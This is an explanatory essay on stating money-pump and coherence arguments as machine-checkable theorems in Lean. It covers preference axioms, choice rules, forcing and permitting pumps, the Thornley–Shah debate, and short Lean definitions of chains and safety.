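# Formal definitions of exploitability and money pumps for machine proof

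## What money pumps are and what a proof assistant checks

A money pump is a set of offers through which an agent, acting on its own preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates this with the usual example of a job offer, set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts available. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate already holds A. He prefers C to A because it pays a lot more, B to C because the better title makes up for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him a $20 bribe for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B back to A. The candidate ends up with the contract he started with and $60 less, and nothing in his preferences prevents another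 round.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, told the money-pump story of a "Mr. S." who pays $25 a time, and they thanked Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation for the idea. Gustafsson traces the term "money pump" to Edwards, Lindman and Phillips in 1965. He also doubts that the 1955 version was meant to show anyone paying for what he could have kept for free. The paper's main objection to Mr. S. was that he cannot choose rationally. A rational choice is an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and whichever job Mr. S. takes, he would rather have another. This objection doesn't depend on trades or money, but the objection about the $60 does, so it requires definitions of both.

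Gustafsson requires a money-pump argument to describe a possible situation in which agents who violate a proposed rule of rationality, but are otherwise rational, pay for something they could have kept for free. The agents must also know the whole set-up from the start. (The dean's victim seems to learn of each offer only as it arrives, so that story does not meet this requirement.) A coherence theorem would make such arguments mathematical by proving that every agent whose preferences violate a stated rule can be led into a sure loss. Whether any theorem does this is still disputed.

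### Preferences and the four axioms

The basic relation is weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y. For two options X and Y, four cases are possible, depending on whether X ≿ Y holds and whether Y ≿ X holds.

| X ≿ Y? | Y ≿ X? | Relation between X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for X (X ≻ Y) |
| no | yes | strict preference for Y (Y ≻ X) |
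| yes | yes | indifference |
| no | no | preferential gap |

*Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates a gap with someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. An indifferent person has no favourite either, so the two attitudes are hard to tell apart in practice. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference as a gap would not make an agent with otherwise impeccable preferences any easier to exploit. He distinguishes the two attitudes using sourings. A souring of A, written A-minus, is a version of A that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. If I am indifferent between the apple and the orange, a one-cent charge on the apple should make me prefer the orange. If I have a gap, at least some small charges leave me as undecided as before. Gustafsson stipulates this as part of what he means by "gap" and does not argue that people's minds work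 this way.

Under these definitions, nobody can strictly prefer X to Y and also strictly prefer Y to X. By the table, the first preference requires a "no" to the question whether Y ≿ X, and the second requires a "yes". So no agent has both, however foolish, and nobody needs a money pump to show that having both would be irrational. Davidson and colleagues instead took strict preference and equivalence as two basic relations, so they needed an axiom to rule out such a pair: for any two alternatives, exactly one of "x over y", "y over x" and "x equivalent to y" holds. The axiom also rules out gaps, where none of the three holds. They recognized that it may be senseless to ask whether the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and answered that the axiom covers only sets of alternatives that the agent can compare.

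Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational preference under risk, rests on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: an agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, finds X at least as good as Z.
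- Independence: an agent that strictly prefers X to Y still prefers the first after the same chance of some third lottery Z replaces part of each.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it strictly prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and Y to some other gamble between them.

It's easy to imagine sensible people who break these axioms, and *Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example for each. The apple and the orange are its example for completeness. Transitivity fails for a coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because she can't taste the difference, but who can taste the difference between one and three and prefers three. Independence fails for someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The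 second pair is the first pair with a one-third chance of nothing mixed into each side (two thirds of one half is one third), so the axiom requires the same preference in both. Continuity fails for a person who prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however tiny, to get the second.

If an agent satisfies all four axioms, there is a utility function u that assigns a number to each outcome o, such that for any lotteries X and Y with finitely many possible outcomes

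X ≿ Y if and only if Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of o in X. This is a representation theorem: it describes the preferences of agents who obey the axioms. It contains no trades and no losses, and it leaves open what happens to agents who disobey. Gustafsson tries to supply that other half. He argues that money pumps support the first three axioms, and for continuity he claims only an argument that is almost a money pump.

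A Dutch book is the counterpart for beliefs. It is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together lose money in every possible state. For example, an agent might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The agent then spends $1.20 and collects $1, whatever the weather.

### What a proof assistant does

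A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean, created by Leonardo de Moura in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Each proof assistant implements a particular logic. Lean uses dependent type theory, while Isabelle, another proof assistant, uses simple type theory (van Doorn, *The internals of Lean*, 2024). In both logics, every object has a type, such as "number" or "lottery". The choice of logic affects how people write definitions, but newcomers can start doing mathematics without knowing the logic.

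The user writes definitions, then the statement of a theorem, then a proof, often with the help of automated routines called tactics. Lean translates all of this into a minimal language, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that the system is easier to trust if everything has to pass through a small core. A tactic can be complex or even buggy, because the kernel will reject any bad step it produces. Lean can also export finished proofs for other programs to check independently, as de Moura (2026) notes in *Lean*.

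For a sense of what goes in, here is completeness as Li (2025) writes it in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, a formalisation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in Lean:

`∀ p q : Lottery X, pref p q ∨ pref q p`

This means that for all lotteries p and q over the outcomes X, `pref p q` or `pref q p` holds. Strict preference is then `pref p q ∧ ¬(pref q p)`, the first row of the table above. The name `pref` is there for human readers. The kernel treats it only as a relation between two lotteries, and any relation with the right properties will do. Davidson and colleagues noticed the same thing about their own axioms. Mountains ordered by "higher than" and "the same height as" satisfy their definition of a rational preference ranking, and so do the positive integers.

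When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and in the libraries it imports. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that the theorem depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard ones are harmless. The entry `sorryAx` means that the proof has a gap, and any other entry is an extra axiom that someone declared, unless it comes from a calculation that Lean ran as compiled code. If a coherence proof relied on "rational agents never pay for what they could have kept" as a declared axiom, the list would include it. But the list doesn't cover the theorem's hypotheses or the definition of "rational agent", so someone has to read the statement to find the same assumption there.

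The kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two within a week, each of which let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the second, which worked even against `comparator`, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026). These bugs matter if a proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat or from an AI system whose output nobody has reviewed, which the developers put in the same category. Both bugs required a deliberate attack, but people can choose a bad definition by honest mistake, and fixing the kernel doesn't correct that.

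Lean's developers separate the question "does the theorem have a valid proof" from the question "what does the theorem statement mean", and even their strictest procedure leaves the second to a person. If there is doubt, the Lean Language Reference recommends carefully investigating the statement and every definition it refers to. Suppose a user defines `Exploitable` to mean "has a preferential gap somewhere". The theorem "every agent with a preferential gap is exploitable" then has a one-line proof, which the kernel will accept even though the theorem doesn't show that any agent loses money.

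A slip can be much harder to see than that one, and Li's continuity axiom contains an example. The version in the list above applies when an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Li's formula requires strict preference only between X and Z, and weak preference between X and Y and between Y and Z, so Y can be X itself. Suppose X and Y are both a car, Z is a bicycle, and the agent strictly prefers the car to the bicycle. The axiom then implies that the agent strictly prefers some gamble between the car and the bicycle, with a real chance of getting the bicycle, to simply having the car. Independence implies the opposite. The gamble replaces part of the car's probability with the bicycle, so an agent that prefers the car to the bicycle must prefer the car to the gamble.

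No agent can do both, so an agent that satisfies the axioms as Li prints them, in both the mathematical notation and the Lean code, cannot strictly prefer any lottery to another. With completeness, it must be indifferent between all lotteries. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome represents that agent's preferences. The theorem is therefore true of every agent the axioms allow, and a kernel should accept a correct proof of it, but it isn't the theorem that a reader of the English description would expect. Requiring strict preference at both steps fixes the problem.

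### What a formal statement has to fix

A machine-checkable theorem about the dean must specify the trades, the agent's knowledge and foresight, its ability to commit, and the loss, all of which a story can leave vague.

We specify the trades first because we can't predict what the professor will do from his preferences alone. We have to state which swaps the dean may offer, in what order, and when the professor will accept. If he prefers C to A by only $5, he will refuse to pay $20 to swap A for C, so the money pump never starts.

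The outcome also depends on what the professor knows. Suppose he learns beforehand that there will be exactly three offers. He can see that if he accepts the second, he will also accept the third and end up back at A, $60 poorer. On Gustafsson's analysis of this kind of case, a professor with foresight takes the first swap and refuses the second. He has then paid $20 for a job he prefers to the one he had, which is hardly exploitation. Gustafsson has other sequences of offers meant to exploit people who look ahead, so foresight doesn't defeat the argument, but it does change which trades the theorem needs.

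A professor with the power to commit could decide before the first offer to refuse them all, keep to that decision, and leave with contract A and all his money. Whoever writes the definition decides whether the formal agent can do the same, even though it would prefer to accept each offer when it is made.

The loss needs a precise definition. Suppose the dean is called away after the second swap, before the professor has lost the full $60. The professor is $40 poorer and holds contract B, which he likes less than the contract A he started with, so he is worse off by his own preferences. But he has not been pumped by Gustafsson's definition, because he no longer has A and so has not paid for something he could have kept for free. Bets raise the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, both the Dutch book theorem and its converse depend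 on what "bet" and "sure loss" mean.

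## Writing the coherence claim as a formula

People usually state the coherence claim in a sentence or two of English. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, put it roughly like this: an agent that doesn't always maximise expected utility will, in at least some situations, make choices that are strictly worse by its own lights than those it would have made by maximising, though these situations may never arise. To check such a claim, a proof assistant needs a definition for "by its own lights", for "some situations" and for everything else in it. With the definitions left blank, the claim looks like this:

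For every preference relation R in class K that violates axiom X, there is a decision tree T in offer class O such that every course that choice rule C allows in T ends in loss.

A decision tree is a formal description of a sequence of choices and chance events, ending in outcomes. A course is one complete way of choosing through it. In Lean, with ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the same sentence is

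`∀ R ∈ K, ¬ X R → ∃ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C R T, Loss R T c`

The blanks are K, X, O, C and Loss. For the dean and the professor, we could fill them as follows.

| Blank | Meaning | The dean's version |
|---|---|---|
| K | the preference relations that the theorem covers | every relation over the three contracts, with any amount of money paid |
| X | the rule on preferences | no cycles of strict preference |
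| O | the offer class, the set of trees that the theorem may use | any series of up to three swaps, each for a bribe |
| C | the choice rule, which fixes the courses open to an agent with relation R in tree T | accept a swap if and only if you prefer the result |
| Loss | what counts as ending badly | finishing with the contract you started with and less money |

Because "for every relation" comes before "there is a tree", the dean may study the professor's preferences before he plans his offers. Suppose a second professor has the opposite cycle and prefers A to C, C to B and B to A. He turns down the dean's first offer, A to C, so the dean has to offer the swaps in the opposite direction. If "there is a tree" came first, one series of offers would have to work on every professor with a cycle. No fixed bribe is small enough for that, because some professor with a cycle will always value each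 swap at less than the bribe.

The formula also has no term for rationality. To get from "loses in some possible tree" to "is irrational", *Money-Pump Arguments* uses a separate premise, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability. Under this principle, preferences that force you to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation are irrational in every situation. Gustafsson thinks there is no rational luck, so whether you are rational shouldn't depend on whether you happen to meet the dean. He lists the possibility of the tree as a further assumption, since some outcomes may not be able to occur in the order the pump needs. If you define O to contain the tree, you have already assumed this.

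A strong assumption in K is easy to overlook. Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so for those three axioms K contains only complete relations. A fourth theorem, with every relation in its K, could cover the remaining cases by showing that agents with preferential gaps lose. An agent without gaps that violates another axiom would then lose by one of the first three theorems. But if the theorem about completeness fails, an agent with a single gap can violate independence as well, and none of the other three theorems applies to it.

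### Relation, choice function or policy

The formula represents the agent as a preference relation because the axioms are conditions on relations. We could instead represent the agent's behaviour, either with a choice function, which takes a menu of options and returns the ones the agent may pick, or with a policy, which assigns a move to every choice node in a tree. Behaviour is easier to observe than preference, but starting from it can change which axiom an agent violates, or mean that no agent violates any axiom.

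Thornley's example of a preferential gap is between a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B), where adding or removing a dollar doesn't create a preference for either one. Someone who is indifferent between A and B would prefer B to A-minus, the egg with a dollar taken away, but someone with this gap would not.

| Menu | Indifferent person may pick | Person with the gap may pick |
|---|---|---|
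| A, A-minus | A | A |
| A, B | A or B | A or B |
| A-minus, B | B | A-minus or B |

If all we have is the choice function, we must define preference in terms of it. The obvious definition, that X ≿ Y whenever the agent may pick X from a menu of X and Y, makes completeness automatic, because the agent has to be able to pick something from every pair. By this definition, the person with the gap is indifferent between the egg and the album, indifferent between the album and the soured egg, and strictly prefers the egg to the soured egg. She now violates transitivity, although her behaviour hasn't changed. Thornley thinks "the agent has to choose something" is a bad argument for completeness, because people can pick arbitrarily between two things without being indifferent. The definition builds that argument into the proof without stating it, so readers won't see it.

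Policies create a bigger problem. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's objection that any behaviour can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function. For example, we can give utility 1 to every history in which the agent made exactly the moves its policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. The policy is then certain to get 1, the highest possible utility. The professor who pays $60 to get back to contract A is maximising a utility function that gives 1 to "accept, accept, accept". If X means "maximises some utility function over histories", nobody violates X, so the formula is true because it applies to no one.

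The 2019 post concludes that Shah is broadly right, but that the issue is more complex than he suggests. Restricting utility to final outcomes doesn't solve the problem in a single tree, because assigning a utility of 1 to "contract A less $60" works just as well. A theorem about policies therefore needs either behaviour across several trees or a fact about the agent that we fix beforehand, such as that the professor prefers more money to less.

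### Every course or some course

The formula says "every course". Replacing this with "some course" gives a different theorem, about a different kind of money pump. In a forcing pump, as *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, rationality requires the agent to go along with the exploitation at each step. In a permitting pump, rationality permits the agent to go along at each step. If C returns the courses that rationality permits, "every course ends in loss" describes forcing pumps and "some course ends in loss" describes permitting ones. (Gustafsson also has a "non-prohibiting" pump, in which rationality doesn't prohibit any of the steps. The formula can't separate this from a permitting pump, because a course is either in C or outside it.)

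His Single-Souring Money Pump shows the difference. Suppose I have an apple and can't compare it with an orange, and a one-cent charge on the apple leaves me just as undecided. You first offer to swap my apple for the orange. If I accept, you then offer to swap the orange for the apple, for one cent. Let the choice rule be that I judge each offer alone and may accept anything that I don't find worse than what I hold. Three courses are open to me:

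- I refuse the first swap and keep the apple.
- I accept the first swap, refuse the second and keep the orange.
- I accept both, and have the apple and one cent less.

Only the last is a loss, so "some course ends in loss" is true and "every course ends in loss" is false.

The same steps work for any gap. Gustafsson stipulates that a gap survives some small souring of at least one of its two options. Because the tree comes after the relation in the formula, we can choose a tree that starts the agent with that option. So every agent with a gap has a tree in which some course ends in loss. With "some course" in the formula and this choice rule, we get a coherence theorem for completeness that a proof assistant could check in a few lines.

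Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps implausible as exploitation schemes, because the exploiter may end up having only swapped an orange for an apple. He then builds a forcing pump for completeness from further premises. Thornley objects to the choice rule, because an agent could remember the apple it gave up and refuse anything worse.

English versions of the coherence claim often leave unclear which of the two readings is meant. Thornley's version is that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are "liable to pursue" dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. "Liable" could mean "some course" or "every course". When a commenter pressed him, he restated the claim in terms of what the agent "will" do in at least one situation, which is closer to "every course".

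Sami Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), has a pair of terms for agents who escape. An agent is unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing pumps, and opportunistic if it is immune to all non-forcing ones. He calls an agent that is both "invulnerable". In the notation of the formula, with O as the set of all trees under consideration, these become:

- Unexploitable: in every tree in O, at least one course in C avoids loss.
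- Opportunistic: in every tree in O, every course in C avoids loss.

In the apple and orange example, I fail the second test but pass the first, at least in that tree. Petersen's opportunism also covers sure gains that an agent passes up. John Wentworth suggested that agents with gaps trade only when they strictly prefer the new item, which would save me the cent. But if your second offer had been the apple plus a cent, that rule would have made me refuse the orange and miss a free cent. This counts against me only if Loss includes missed gains.

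### When the choice rule allows nothing

Petersen describes opportunism as the stronger of the two conditions, but this holds only if at least one course exists. If there are no courses, it is vacuously true that every course avoids loss, but false that at least one does.

A natural choice rule, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule, permits an option if and only if the agent strictly prefers no available option to it. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and all three are available, the rule permits none of them, so the set of allowed courses is empty.

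"Every course ends in loss" is now true, because there is no course that could be an exception. "Some course ends in loss" is false, because there are no courses. In Petersen's terms as translated above, the agent is opportunistic but exploitable. "Every course ends in a gain of a million dollars" is also true of it. The tree contains no trade, fee or soured option, yet if a file defined forcing as "every course ends in loss", the kernel would correctly accept a very short proof that cyclic preferences force an agent into a loss.

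An empty set of choices may be a good reason to object to cyclic preferences, as it was for Davidson and colleagues in the case of Mr. S, but it isn't a loss.

An agent that judges each swap alone never has this problem, since in a menu of two there is always an option that nothing beats. The problem arises when an agent compares whole plans. In Gustafsson's version of the dean's offers, where only the last swap costs anything, the available plans lead to A, B, C and A-minus, and each of these is worse than another. He therefore replaces the rule with what he calls the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option X only if some available Y beats both X and everything that X beats. A is permitted because C, which beats A, doesn't beat B, and A does. B and C are permitted for similar reasons. A-minus is excluded because A beats both it and everything it beats. The agent now has three permitted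 plans, so "every course" refers to something.

Another repair is to keep the Maximization Rule and require that the set of courses isn't empty. This condition must go in the conclusion, which becomes "there is a tree in which the agent has at least one course, and every course ends in loss". If the condition instead restricts K to agents who always have something to choose, and O contains the three-way menu, then K excludes every agent with the cycle A, B, C, and the theorem is only vacuously true of them.

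Even with a non-empty set, "every course" can include cases that Gustafsson wouldn't call forcing. In his Three-Way Money Pump, the agent first goes one of three ways, which lead to a choice between A-minus and B, between B-minus and C, or between C-minus and A. The sourings are small enough that the agent prefers the soured option each time, so it always ends with a soured version of something it could have had unsoured by choosing differently. But if it started with A and ends with B-minus or C-minus, it hasn't paid for anything it could have kept, and it even prefers C-minus to A. Gustafsson therefore doesn't accept this tree as a money pump. Every course satisfies Loss if Loss means "ended with a souring of something it could have reached", but only one of the three does if Loss means "ended with a souring of what it started with".

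### From violation to loss, and from compliance to safety

The formula runs from violation to loss. There is also a claim in the other direction, from compliance to safety:

`∀ R ∈ K, X R → ∀ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C R T, ¬ Loss R T c`

In words, an agent that obeys X never ends with a loss in any tree. A proof of this leaves open whether agents that disobey X also avoid loss in every tree, so it is not a coherence theorem, though it is easily mistaken for one.

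For example, let X be the rule "have no strict preferences", and let Loss mean ending with one option when you could have kept another that you strictly prefer. An agent that is indifferent between all options can't lose, so complying with X implies safety, but nobody would conclude from this that we should all be indifferent. Many agents with strict preferences are also safe, so the claim that violating X implies Loss is false.

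Petersen's theorems show that an agent is immune to pumps if its preferences have no cycle of a certain kind and it follows a particular choice rule. They derive safety from compliance, but they also matter for inferring compliance from safety, because they don't assume completeness. If an agent with a gap is safe in every tree in O under some choice rule, then the formula with X as completeness is false for that O and that rule. It may still be true for a different rule, as it was for me with the apple and the orange.

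An argument for an axiom also needs the second direction. If agents who obey the axiom also lose, the losses of those who disobey are no reason to obey. Gustafsson considers the objection that even agents who conform to expected utility theory seem exploitable in some infinite series of trade offers. He answers that they avoid exploitation as long as they use foresight. A proof has to deal with this case only if O can contain infinite trees.

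### What the usual theorems cover

Thornley checked the results that people call coherence theorems and found that none of them states that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies.

| Theorem | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | preferences over lotteries with known probabilities | an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if it satisfies the four axioms |
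| Savage | preferences, with no probabilities given | a similar result, in which the probabilities come from the preferences |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | preferences among propositions | another representation theorem of this type |
| Cox | degrees of belief | beliefs that satisfy certain axioms have the same structure as probabilities |
| Dutch book theorems | degrees of belief, and how the agent revises them | a set of acceptable bets guarantees a loss if and only if the beliefs violate the probability axioms, or the agent revises them by some rule other than conditionalization |
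| complete class | policies for acting on observations | no other policy strictly dominates a policy if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that are all above zero |

(Conditionalization means that when you learn E, your new probability for anything is your old probability for it given E.)

The first four contain no loss, so they can't fill the last blank of the formula. The Dutch book theorems do contain a loss, and Thornley states them in both directions. But their X is a rule about beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey the probability axioms can still have a gap between an apple and an orange.

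The complete class theorem comes closest. Suppose taking an umbrella scores 3 if it rains and 1 if it stays dry, taking a sunhat scores 1 if it rains and 3 if it stays dry, and staying in bed scores 1.5 either way. Neither the umbrella nor the sunhat dominates bed, because each scores lower than bed in one kind of weather. Tossing a coin between them does dominate bed, because it scores 2 on average in both. Bed also never maximises expected utility. If the probability of rain is p, the umbrella has an expected score of 1 + 2p and the sunhat 3 − 2p, and at least one of these is always 2 or more. So the example fits the theorem, provided that tossing a coin counts as an available policy. But the example starts with scores, which rank all the results in any given weather without gaps or cycles, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive before the theorem is applied. I couldn't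 include my apple and orange, because there is no score I could give them. Thornley concludes that the theorem can't show that agents must have complete preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

Many of the replies were about the word "coherence". One commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Thornley's post appeared, called the title plainly wrong because the theorems he lists are real and concern agents that act with a certain kind of coherence. The commenter argued that Thornley's reasoning would also let someone write that there are no voting impossibility theorems, because nobody has proved the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting methods. Another comment gave a looser definition of "coherence theorem", as a proof that an agent has a certain property if it follows certain principles. Thornley accepted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem counts on that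 definition, but replied that the claim about dominated strategies would still have no theorem to support it.

Shah offered a theorem in the comments. His agent is a function A that assigns to each pair of worlds the amount of money it would pay to move from the first to the second, which is negative if it would have to receive money. Assume that the agent never makes a net payment over a series of moves that ends where it started. Then if A(w₁, w₂) and A(w₂, w₃) are both positive, A(w₃, w₁) must be negative, because otherwise going round all three would cost the agent money. For example, if it pays $2 for the first move and $3 for the second, it has to demand at least $5 for the third. This is an instance of the formula in contrapositive form, since an agent that breaks the rule has a tree in which it loses. Shah pointed out that his definition assumes completeness, because the function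 has to return a number for every pair of worlds, which excludes an agent with a preference gap. Thornley agreed that this was a theorem, but said that it rules out only cycles of strict preference. Expected utility theory needs transitivity of weak preference, and he agrees with Gustafsson that a money pump for this requires completeness.

The two also disagreed about what makes something a theorem. Thornley had written that the conclusions of money-pump arguments aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions. Shah replied that theorems typically have the form "suppose X, then Y", and asked what X is if not an assumption. Thornley answered that a theorem supposes X only within the proof, and is true whether or not X is. A proof assistant makes it easy to turn each of Gustafsson's premises into a hypothesis, and if his reasoning is valid, the result is a theorem. People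 can then still dispute whether real agents satisfy the hypotheses.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that there are no coherence theorems on Thornley's definition, though he found the definition odd. He also thought the mistake was minor, because adding "with complete and transitive preferences" after "agent" would make the claim a fair description of the complete class theorem, and nobody should expect an English summary to list every condition. Thornley replied that the omission matters because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what coherence arguments are meant to establish. Thornley has the better case. A summary may leave out a condition that readers would grant, but whether agents must have complete preferences is the question in dispute. A formal statement has to include the condition, either in K or in the type of the agent, as Shah's function A does.

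## Specifying the trades and when the agent accepts them

The simplest offer class contains only chains of single swaps. An agent holds one option, you offer another in exchange, and the agent accepts or refuses. After finitely many offers you stop. The agent is myopic, meaning that it judges each offer as if no others were coming. It has lost if it strictly prefers what it held at the start to what it holds at the end. (The next section compares this with other meanings of loss. Its advantage here is that it needs no money.)

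Refused offers change nothing, so we can leave them out and consider only chains x₀, x₁, …, xₙ in which the agent accepts every swap from one option to the next. A chain is a loss if x₀ ≻ xₙ. We call an agent safe if it would accept no chain that is a loss.

We still have to decide when it accepts. Each of these rules sounds sensible enough:

- Strict rule: accept only what you strictly prefer to what you hold.
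- Weak rule: accept whatever you find at least as good as what you hold.
- Not-worse rule: accept anything, unless you strictly prefer what you hold.

The strict, weak and not-worse rules disagree only about swaps in which neither option is strictly better. The agent refuses all of these swaps under the strict rule and accepts them all under the not-worse rule. Under the weak rule, it accepts if it is indifferent and refuses if it has a preferential gap. The choice of rule determines which axiom we can prove.

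### What each rule lets us prove

An agent that follows the strict rule is safe if and only if it has no cycle of strict preference. Suppose it loses on some chain. It accepted every swap, so xₙ ≻ xₙ₋₁ ≻ … ≻ x₀, and it lost, so x₀ ≻ xₙ, which completes a cycle. Conversely, if there is a cycle, an agent can start with any option on it and be offered the others in order, each of which it strictly prefers to the one before. It accepts them all, and then strictly prefers its starting option to the one it holds. The professor, for example, goes from A to C to B, and would then rather have A.

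For the weak rule, the same proof works with ≿ in place of ≻ at every accepted swap. Only the closing step, x₀ ≻ xₙ, has to be strict. So the agent is safe if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls such an agent Suzumura consistent. The coffee drinker from the first section fails this test. She will swap three lumps for two and two for one because she can't taste either difference, but she prefers three to one.

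The not-worse rule needs a stronger condition, negative transitivity: whenever x ≻ z, every option y satisfies x ≻ y or y ≻ z. If the condition fails for some x, y and z, an agent that starts with x and is offered y and then z accepts both, because neither swap is to something strictly worse. It has then lost, because x ≻ z. Conversely, suppose negative transitivity holds and some chain is a loss, so x₀ ≻ xₙ. Then either x₀ ≻ xₙ₋₁ or xₙ₋₁ ≻ xₙ. The agent accepted the last swap, so xₙ₋₁ ≻ xₙ is false, and therefore x₀ ≻ xₙ₋₁. Repeating this argument for each earlier swap gives x₀ ≻ x₀, which is impossible.

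If there are only finitely many options, negative transitivity gives us a utility function. Say that x beats y if x ≻ y, and let u(x) be the number of options that x beats. Then x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y):

- Suppose x beats y, and take any z that y beats. By negative transitivity, either y ≻ x or x ≻ z. The first is impossible, so x beats z. So x beats everything that y beats, and y as well, which gives it the higher count.
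- Suppose x doesn't beat y, and take any z that x beats. Either x ≻ y or y ≻ z, and the first is false, so y beats z. So y beats everything that x beats, and x can't have the higher count.

Without the condition, one option can score higher than another even though the agent doesn't prefer it. For example, the person with a gap between an apple and an orange prefers the apple to the soured apple, so the apple scores 1. She doesn't prefer the orange to either apple, so it scores 0. The apple therefore scores higher than the orange, although she doesn't prefer it to the orange.

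| Agent | Strict rule | Weak rule | Not-worse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The professor, with a strict cycle | loses | loses | loses |
| The coffee drinker, with undetectable differences | safe | loses | loses |
| The person with a gap between apple and orange | safe | safe | loses |

The utility function here only ranks options. The model doesn't involve probability, so it doesn't follow that the agent maximises expected utility. Completeness doesn't quite follow either, because relabelling an agent's indifferences as gaps doesn't change its strict preferences, and so doesn't change whether it is safe under the not-worse rule. Safety does exclude any gap that remains after some souring (a slight worsening) of one option, which includes every gap on Gustafsson's definition.

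The not-worse rule gave us a coherence theorem against preferential gaps in the previous section. But it's odd to say that an agent *will* accept every swap it doesn't disprefer, since it would then swap the apple for the orange and back for as long as you kept offering. It's more natural to say that it *may* accept, and the theorem is then about agents that permit pumps. *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, a post that builds a formal game between an agent and a bookie, lets the bookie choose whenever the agent has no favourite, on the grounds that we wouldn't call an agent immune if it sometimes escaped only by picking at random. That's fair to an agent that does pick at random, but not to Thornley's agent, which remembers what it gave up.

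If preferences are complete, "not strictly worse" and "at least as good" mean the same thing, so the weak and not-worse rules give the same result. Safety under either is then equivalent to transitivity. Without completeness, the two rules can give different results. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* cites a result by Bossert and Suzumura that an agent is Suzumura consistent exactly when the gaps in its preferences could be filled to give a complete and transitive ranking. Safety under the weak rule therefore requires only that the gaps could be filled in this way.

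Petersen's first proposition is that Suzumura-consistent agents are immune to forcing pumps even if they are myopic. For chains of single swaps, the weaker assumption of no strict cycles is enough, because an agent has to accept a swap only when the new option is strictly better.

### The same model in Lean

In Lean, the model needs a definition of strict preference, a type of chains, and a definition of safety. `Acc x y` means that an agent holding x accepts y.

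```
def Strict (R : α → α → Prop) (x y : α) : Prop :=
  R x y ∧ ¬ R y x

inductive Chain (Acc : α → α → Prop) : α → α → Prop
  | stay (x : α) : Chain Acc x x
  | swap {x y z : α} : Chain Acc x y → Acc y z → Chain Acc x z

def Safe (R Acc : α → α → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, Chain Acc x y → ¬ Strict R x y
```

The acceptance rules are then one line each:

- Strict rule: `fun x y => Strict R y x`
- Weak rule: `fun x y => R y x`
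- Not-worse rule: `fun x y => ¬ Strict R x y`

The theorem for the not-worse rule has this statement:

```
Safe R (fun x y => ¬ Strict R x y) ↔
  ∀ x y z, Strict R x z → Strict R x y ∨ Strict R y z
```

Its proof is the argument above, written as an induction on the length of the chain. The order of `x` and `y` in the strict rule matters. If someone writes the rule as `fun x y => Strict R x y`, the agent accepts a swap only when the swap makes things worse, and the agent is safe if and only if it has no strict preferences. This is also a theorem, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

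### Armstrong's money pumps

Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* defines a money pump as a series of trades that brings you back to where you started, in which every trade is indifferent or advantageous to you and at least one is advantageous. The exploiter charges a tiny amount for the advantageous trade, so you finish strictly poorer. In a strict money pump, every trade is advantageous.

A money pump is a cycle of weak preferences with at least one strict preference, so an agent has no money pumps exactly when its preferences are Suzumura consistent. A strict money pump is a cycle in which every preference is strict.

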